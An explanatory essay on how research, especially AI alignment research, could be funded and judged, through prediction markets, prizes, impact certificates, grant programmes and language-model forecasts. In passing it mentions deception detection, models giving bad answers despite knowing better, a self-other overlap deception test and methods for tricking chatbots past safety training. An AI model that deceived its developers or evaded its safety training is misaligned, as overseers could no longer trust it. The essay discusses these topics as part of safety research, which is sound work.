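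About a year and a half passed between the first promising papers and a major team's change of course, which is quick for research. But the delay could have been shorter, since linear probes were available from the beginning. One commenter on the Google DeepMind results had found in 2023 that another very simple method, subtracting the average activity for one class of examples from that for another, worked well for both detecting and steering. The finding appeared only as one figure in a larger paper. The popularity of sparse autoencoders in 2024 was weak evidence that simpler methods were worse, because few people had compared them.

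A fund that bets badly loses money whether or not its managers want to know, but nobody forced Google DeepMind's team to test its own work. The researchers had to choose a test that could count against that work, run it, and publish the result. They published it as informal notes because they did not think it would make a good paper.

The team now advises researchers to test their ideas on practical tasks, and says that even exploratory projects should look for such a task after about two weeks. It admits that people can fool themselves with these tasks too. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would score well but miss real deception.

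In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that requiring work to pay off within ten years steers people away from the most important science, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps, so anyone who thinks modest steps can make AI safe enough should prefer them. Who is right may depend on the direction. A team with a tool for reading networks can try it on disguised requests within weeks. Someone studying how goals form in systems that do not exist yet has no comparable test, so a funder who insists on one will support other work instead.

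## Attempts to supply the missing conditions

Funders and researchers have tried to give research some of the conditions that financial markets have, mainly through bets, prizes, grants for neglected work and automated forecasts.

### Bets on scientific questions

In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), Hanson complained that academics get ahead by being popular and eloquent, whether or not they are right. He proposed that they bet on scientific questions, an idea a journal later published as *Could gambling save science?* (1995). Bets would supply profit capture, since anyone who knows better than the market could make money by betting. They would also speed up feedback, because market prices move as evidence comes in, often long before anyone can settle the question.

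In Hanson's design, a bank sells a pair of coupons for $10. One pays $10 if a claim proves true and the other pays $10 if it proves false, so the bank takes no risk. People trade the coupons, and a price of $3.20 for the first implies a 32 per cent chance that the claim is true. A funder who wants an answer can pay for an automated trader that always offers to buy and sell. The trader's losses go to people who move the price towards the final verdict, so the funder is in effect paying them for information.

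The usual automated trader follows a logarithmic rule. Someone who moves the market's probability for the outcome that actually happens from p to q earns

b · ln(q / p)

where b sets the size of the subsidy. Suppose b is $1,000 and the market puts a claim at 50 per cent. A researcher with good reason to put it at 80 per cent buys until the price gets there, then gains $470 if the claim is true and loses $916 if it is false. The expected gain is $193. The funder can lose at most $693, however many people trade.

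Hanson imagined a foundation that subsidises bets on the mass of the neutrino, a very light particle. The market price implies a chance of about 5 per cent that the mass is high. A laboratory spends $300,000 on a measurement, finds that the chance is at most 0.1 per cent, and bets against a high mass while the price still implies 4 per cent. It then publishes, waits until the implied chance has fallen to 0.7 per cent, and sells at a gain of $400,000. The foundation has chosen a question without having to choose a researcher or a method. But the laboratory would need roughly $15 million in capital to make that much, because it buys $1 coupons at about 97 cents and sells them at about 99.

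The first market on whether published studies would replicate came from this proposal. According to Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015), the economist Anna Dreber found a psychology study "cute, but unlikely to be true", and her roommate Thomas Pfeiffer told her about Hanson's paper.

Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled four such projects. In each, teams repeated published experiments, usually with more participants. Before the results came out, other researchers received tokens and spent 10 to 14 days trading contracts that paid one token if a finding replicated. They could exchange their winnings for money. A final price of at least half a token counted as a prediction that the finding would replicate:

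| Field | Findings | Replicated | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, three journals | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, many laboratories | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| Social science in Science and Nature | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |

The traders had some idea of which findings would replicate, but they were too optimistic. The average price implied that 63 per cent would. In economics, the traders did no better than someone who predicted that every finding would replicate. Betting may also have added little, because the same traders were surveyed before the markets opened, and their average estimates tracked the results almost as closely as the prices did.

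Later tests gave similar or weaker results. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* covers forecasts for 3,000 papers. For the 37 papers that the researchers could check against strong replications, markets were right 73 per cent of the time and structured group discussions 68 per cent. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found only suggestive evidence that prices predicted the results, and concluded that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting one.

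Researchers have also used a market to choose which experiments to repeat. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, traders bet on whether 41 experiments would replicate, knowing that the team would repeat the 12 with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest and two drawn at random. Of the top 12, 83 per cent replicated, compared with 33 per cent of the bottom 12.

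All these bets concerned published results. Someone opening a new direction needs to know how new experiments will turn out, and the evidence that markets can predict this is less encouraging. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* describes bets on 22 hypotheses that researchers in an American defence programme were about to test with new experiments. Neither the market nor a survey predicted the outcomes well, although only 39 people traded.

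### Why a direction is harder to bet on

A replication market is easy to settle because everyone agrees beforehand on a procedure and a threshold, usually a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. A bet that a research direction will prove useful has no such test, so somebody has to decide what counts as useful, how useful is enough, and when to judge it. Hanson suggested that people who think an idea is wrong but likely to inspire something interesting could bet that it will, and admitted that such questions would be "harder to judge".

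Bets on research questions would also take longer to settle. Hanson answers that people buy forty-year bonds without planning to hold them for forty years, because they can sell at any time. He calculated that the price of a bet on a ten-year question should move about as much from day to day as a share price does. He conceded that less information comes out each year on slower questions, so traders can earn less from it. A patient trader could also hold the price at the wrong level until other traders gave up.

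Another problem is that a direction nobody works on produces nothing to judge, so the bet has to be conditional. For example, traders could bet on whether a panel in 2035 will rank direction D among the ten most useful, and get their stakes back if nobody spends at least $5 million on D by 2030. Suppose a coupon that pays $1 if D makes the list costs 20 cents, and a trader knows it should cost 40. If there is a 5 per cent chance that anyone will fund D, the trader can expect to gain one cent on a stake that stays locked up for years. Few people would bother, so prices would be least informative for the most neglected directions.

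Such a price can also overstate what a funder could expect from supporting D today. If funders would put money into D only after an encouraging early result, the price reflects how useful D would be given that result. A funder could solve both problems by promising to pay for a few directions chosen at random, much as the team with the 41 experiments repeated two at random. But each direction chosen would cost $5 million instead of the price of one more experiment.

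### Prizes and payment after the fact

Hanson thought of his markets as a kind of prize that a funder can divide among everyone who brings information. *Reply to Comments on Could Gambling Save Science?* (Hanson, 1995) compares prizes with peer review. Under peer review, the funder has to choose good reviewers, monitor the researcher and bear the loss if the project fails. With a prize, the funder pays only for a result, and the researcher or laboratory bears the risk. An unclaimed prize costs almost nothing, so a funder can offer prizes for many problems without knowing which ones are solvable. Hanson describes this as a trade-off, because the arrangements that protect researchers from risk also give them the weakest incentives.

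Alignment prizes have mostly been small. According to *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, one contest drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds and paid out $15,000, $15,000, $10,000 and $20,000. Mowshowitz and Slepnev reported in *Announcement* that Paul Christiano funded the last round, and that its winners included Alexander Turner, for a way to penalise AI systems for side effects, and Wei Dai, for essays on neglected problems.

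Over the four rounds, the average entry earned about $600. In the comments on the *Announcement*, one of the organisers said that the prize had offered too little money and prestige, and that people usually will not work for a chance of money unless the sum is "stupidly large". The winners all seem to have had time for the work already, because alignment was their job or somebody else supported them, so the prize rewarded people who were already able to do the work without making it easier to take on.

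In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, ran a larger contest on the problem that Alice gave up on in Wentworth's story, how to extract information that a model has learned but that does not appear in its output. The centre received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. The awards totalled $274,000, or about $1,400 per proposal received.

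The Alignment Research Center ran a contest that avoided slow feedback. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* explained that, for every training method the centre had thought of, it could describe a case in which the model would give bad answers despite having the information to give good ones. Judges could therefore assess a proposal within weeks by looking for such a case, without training anything. The contest produced many ideas but apparently no breakthrough, and the problem remained open. A proposal may also fail in a real system even if the judges find no counterexample.

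A funder can also reward work that is already finished. Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports a $75,000 award, made outside the contest's rules, to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament the institute had already run. Under a policy of retroactive funding, the funder promises in advance to pay for work that proves useful, without specifying the work.

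Researchers still have to live in the meantime, and impact certificates are supposed to help with that. A certificate is a tradable claim to any later reward for a piece of work. In an invented example, a researcher needs $100,000 for a year's work on D, which has a 20 per cent chance of proving very useful. A foundation has promised to pay $1 million for such work in five years. The expected payment is $200,000, which is worth about $124,000 today to an investor who wants a return of 10 per cent a year. The investor buys 85 per cent of the certificate for $100,000, and the researcher keeps the rest:

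| | The work proves very useful | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Pays $1 million | Pays nothing |
| Investor | Gains $750,000 | Loses $100,000 |
| Researcher | Has $100,000 for the year, then gets $150,000 | Has $100,000 for the year |

With an ordinary grant, the foundation would pay $100,000 in both cases. Here the investor bears the risk and has a reason to look for good researchers whom others have overlooked, as a trader looks for underpriced shares. The foundation only has to judge the work afterwards, which should be easier.

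The arrangement depends on a short wait and a trustworthy foundation. At a return of 10 per cent, if the payment came after ten years, the whole certificate would be worth about $77,000 today, and nobody would pay $100,000 for it. The longest wait that would justify that price is just over seven years. Even with a wait of five years, the certificate is worth only about $75,000 if investors see a 60 per cent chance that the foundation will keep its promise. A certificate's value also cannot fall below zero, so an investor would pay as much for a project that might do great harm as for a safe one if both had the same chance of a reward.

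Christiano and Katja Grace bought impact certificates in a small experiment in 2015, and the cryptocurrency network Optimism has since made retroactive payments on a much larger scale, partly for open-source software. People can see fairly soon whether others use a piece of software, but seven years may not be enough to judge alignment research that can only be properly tested on much more capable systems.

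### Money for neglected work

Some groups look for neglected directions themselves and pay for the work up front. AE Studio is a software consultancy that had about 150 staff when it announced its alignment programme. It originally planned to spend its profits on brain-computer interfaces, which might one day make people intelligent enough to solve alignment. It later concluded that AI was advancing too fast for this plan and began to work on "neglected approaches" to alignment. Its consulting income funds the work, so its researchers can try an idea without an outside funder's approval.

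AE Studio argues that researchers have explored only a small part of the possible approaches. If 100 neglected approaches each have an independent 1 per cent chance of being crucial, the chance that at least one is crucial is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. With 1,000 approaches, it is over 99 per cent.

The company calls this model highly simplified, and the result depends on the assumed 1 per cent, which would make any long enough list of ideas look good. It also depends on the approaches being independent. If there is an even chance that no approach of this kind can work, and otherwise each has a 2 per cent chance, then each still has a 1 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the hundred is crucial falls to 43 per cent. A small team also cannot try a hundred approaches. AE Studio listed ten, and at 1 per cent each, the chance that at least one is crucial is slightly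 less than 10 per cent. That could still be an excellent use of money, but only if the same people would achieve less in an established direction.

The ten ideas include training AI systems on signals from people's brains and lobbying governments to fund alignment research. The one that AE Studio has developed furthest is probably self-other overlap. AE Studio cites evidence that human brains represent the self and other people in overlapping ways, and that this overlap is connected with kindness and cooperation. The researchers give a model pairs of prompts that are alike except that one is about the model and the other about somebody else. They record the model's internal activity for each and train it to reduce the difference

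‖A_self − A_other‖²

while preserving its other abilities. They hope that a model which represents others much as it represents itself will be less inclined to deceive them.

In the main test with language models, a would-be burglar asks the model which room holds the expensive object. A small model from Mistral named the wrong room 74 per cent of the time before the training and 17 per cent afterwards. For two larger models, the rate fell from 100 per cent to 9 and 3 per cent, with little loss of ability. This is a large effect for such a simple method. But many developers would prefer a model that misleads burglars, and the test provides little evidence of how a system with strong reasons to deceive its developers would behave.

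Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* puts the programme at about 15 full-time staff. If they divided their time evenly, each of the ten ideas would get one or two people, well short of the critical mass that some directions need. AE Studio's *AE and AI Alignment* says that the programme has made the wider field more open to neglected approaches, but this is the company's own assessment. Consulting profits let the programme spend longer on an unusual idea, but they do not make it easier to tell whether the idea is good.

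The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, has far more money. When the project launched in 2025, the UK government invited partners to contribute research grants, cloud computing and venture capital for start-ups. The government's February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the £27 million fund. By August, the institute put the first round at over £27 million for over 60 projects, which averages about £450,000 per project, with up to £1 million available to each. It planned a second round.

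According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, projects should either prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, even if the systems attempt them, or produce systems that do not attempt them. The topics include interpretability, complexity theory, game theory, cryptography and cognitive science.

This breadth may help with the shortage of judges as well as the cost of acting. Myers found that scientists want a lot of extra money to move to an unfamiliar topic. The Alignment Project partly avoids this cost by inviting researchers, such as complexity theorists, to apply methods they already know to a new problem. But a single institution draws up the list of topics, so anything it overlooks could affect all the projects at once. The first grants are less than a year old, so it is too soon to know whether the institute chose well.

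### Forecasts instead of prices

Language models might be able to estimate inexpensively how well an idea will work, which would provide a rough substitute for a price. These estimates would help most where few people can judge an idea and testing it takes a long time.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests whether a language model can predict which of two research ideas will work better. The researchers collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways to trick a chatbot into ignoring its safety training, and recorded which had done better on a set of benchmarks. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, let it look up related papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs published after its original training data ended. It picked the better idea 77 per cent of the time. On ideas about language processing, it was right 64.4 per cent of the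 time, while 25 human experts were right 48.9 per cent of the time, no better than chance. OpenAI's o3, a strong model without this training, also did no better than chance.

A forecaster like this could save a lot of work. Suppose 20 out of 100 ideas are good, and a model classifies both good and bad ideas correctly 77 per cent of the time. It would recommend about 34 ideas, 15 of them good, whereas 34 ideas chosen at random would include about seven good ones. With 64 per cent accuracy, it would recommend about 42 ideas, 13 of them good. Such models may also become cheap to run, since *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained models with only 8 billion parameters for a similar task.

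But the two ideas in each pair had the same goal, and researchers had already agreed on benchmarks for it. New directions often involve questions that no benchmark covers. A funder choosing between an unexplored direction and an established one has to compare different goals, and neither paper tested such comparisons.

A public challenge that began in 2025 gives some indication of how well automated forecasts of replications carry over to new material. Teams submitted a probability that each claim would replicate. The organisers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. None of the ten teams beat 0.25 in the first round, but all 15 did in the second, and *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that median accuracy rose from 51 to 63 per cent.

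The claims in the third round came from a different project, on health behaviour, and only eight of 15 teams beat 0.25, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. The models' ratings still separated better claims from worse ones, as 61 per cent of the highest-rated claims replicated, compared with 29 per cent of the lowest-rated. But the models' most confident forecasts were much too confident. With only 41 claims, this may be partly chance, though forecasters would also face a change of subject when judging a research direction nobody has worked on.

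A lack of general forecasting skill is no longer the main obstacle. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares AI systems with professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

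Metaculus asks about events that settle within months and leave a long public record. In the spring round, for instance, it asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Nobody has a comparable record of thousands of research directions and their outcomes, so neither people nor models can use one to practise forecasting.

### Work aimed at the measure

The main objection to prizes, certificates and forecasts is that once a measure brings money, people work to raise the measure, and it becomes a worse guide to what the funder wanted. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

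A measure can go wrong even when no one is cheating. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in Machine Assessment of Replicability*, describe systems built to predict how experts would rate published claims. The systems matched the experts' ratings modestly well but could not predict which claims would replicate. *The Copier Line* raises a similar problem with ForecastBench, the test used in Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* to compare models with exceptionally accurate human forecasters. Some of the test's questions come with a market price, so a model can score well by copying that price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the market price, and none demonstrably beat it. A funder who wants forecasts for research directions that have no market would learn little from such a score.

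Deliberate attempts to raise the scores would make this worse. The 2025 study of research ideas checked that its system did not rely on superficial features such as complexity, but no one writing the papers it used had a reason to fool the system. If funders used its scores, an applicant could have a language model write 100 versions of a mediocre proposal and submit the one with the highest score. If the wording causes random variation in the scores, that version's score will on average be 2.5 standard deviations too high.

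Hanson replies that every system of rewards needs an arbiter of quality, and that subjects that are hard to bet on are also hard for peer review. Researchers already write papers to please reviewers and collect citations. Bets and prizes should therefore be compared with peer review and citations, which are also imperfect measures. This is a good defense of bets and prizes as a supplement to grants, but it does not show that they would do better.

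Bets also have some protection against manipulation that a score lacks, because keeping a price wrong costs money. Hanson imagines a food company that wants to hide evidence that peanut butter is dangerous. To keep the price wrong, the company would have to go on buying losing coupons, and any employee who knew the truth could profit by betting against it. This protection works only if traders expect the bets to be judged honestly eventually.

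Judging a question properly can be expensive, so Hanson proposes settling only some of the questions, chosen at random. Suppose a thorough review of whether a research direction proved useful costs $200,000. Reviewing 100 directions would cost $20 million. If the organisers review only five and multiply the stakes on those five by 20, the reviews cost $1 million and a bettor's expected winnings stay the same. Since nobody knows in advance which directions will be reviewed, researchers gain little from scoring well on a cheap measure if a thorough review would show that their direction wasn't useful. A direction that needs ten years to show its worth would still have to wait ten years for its review.
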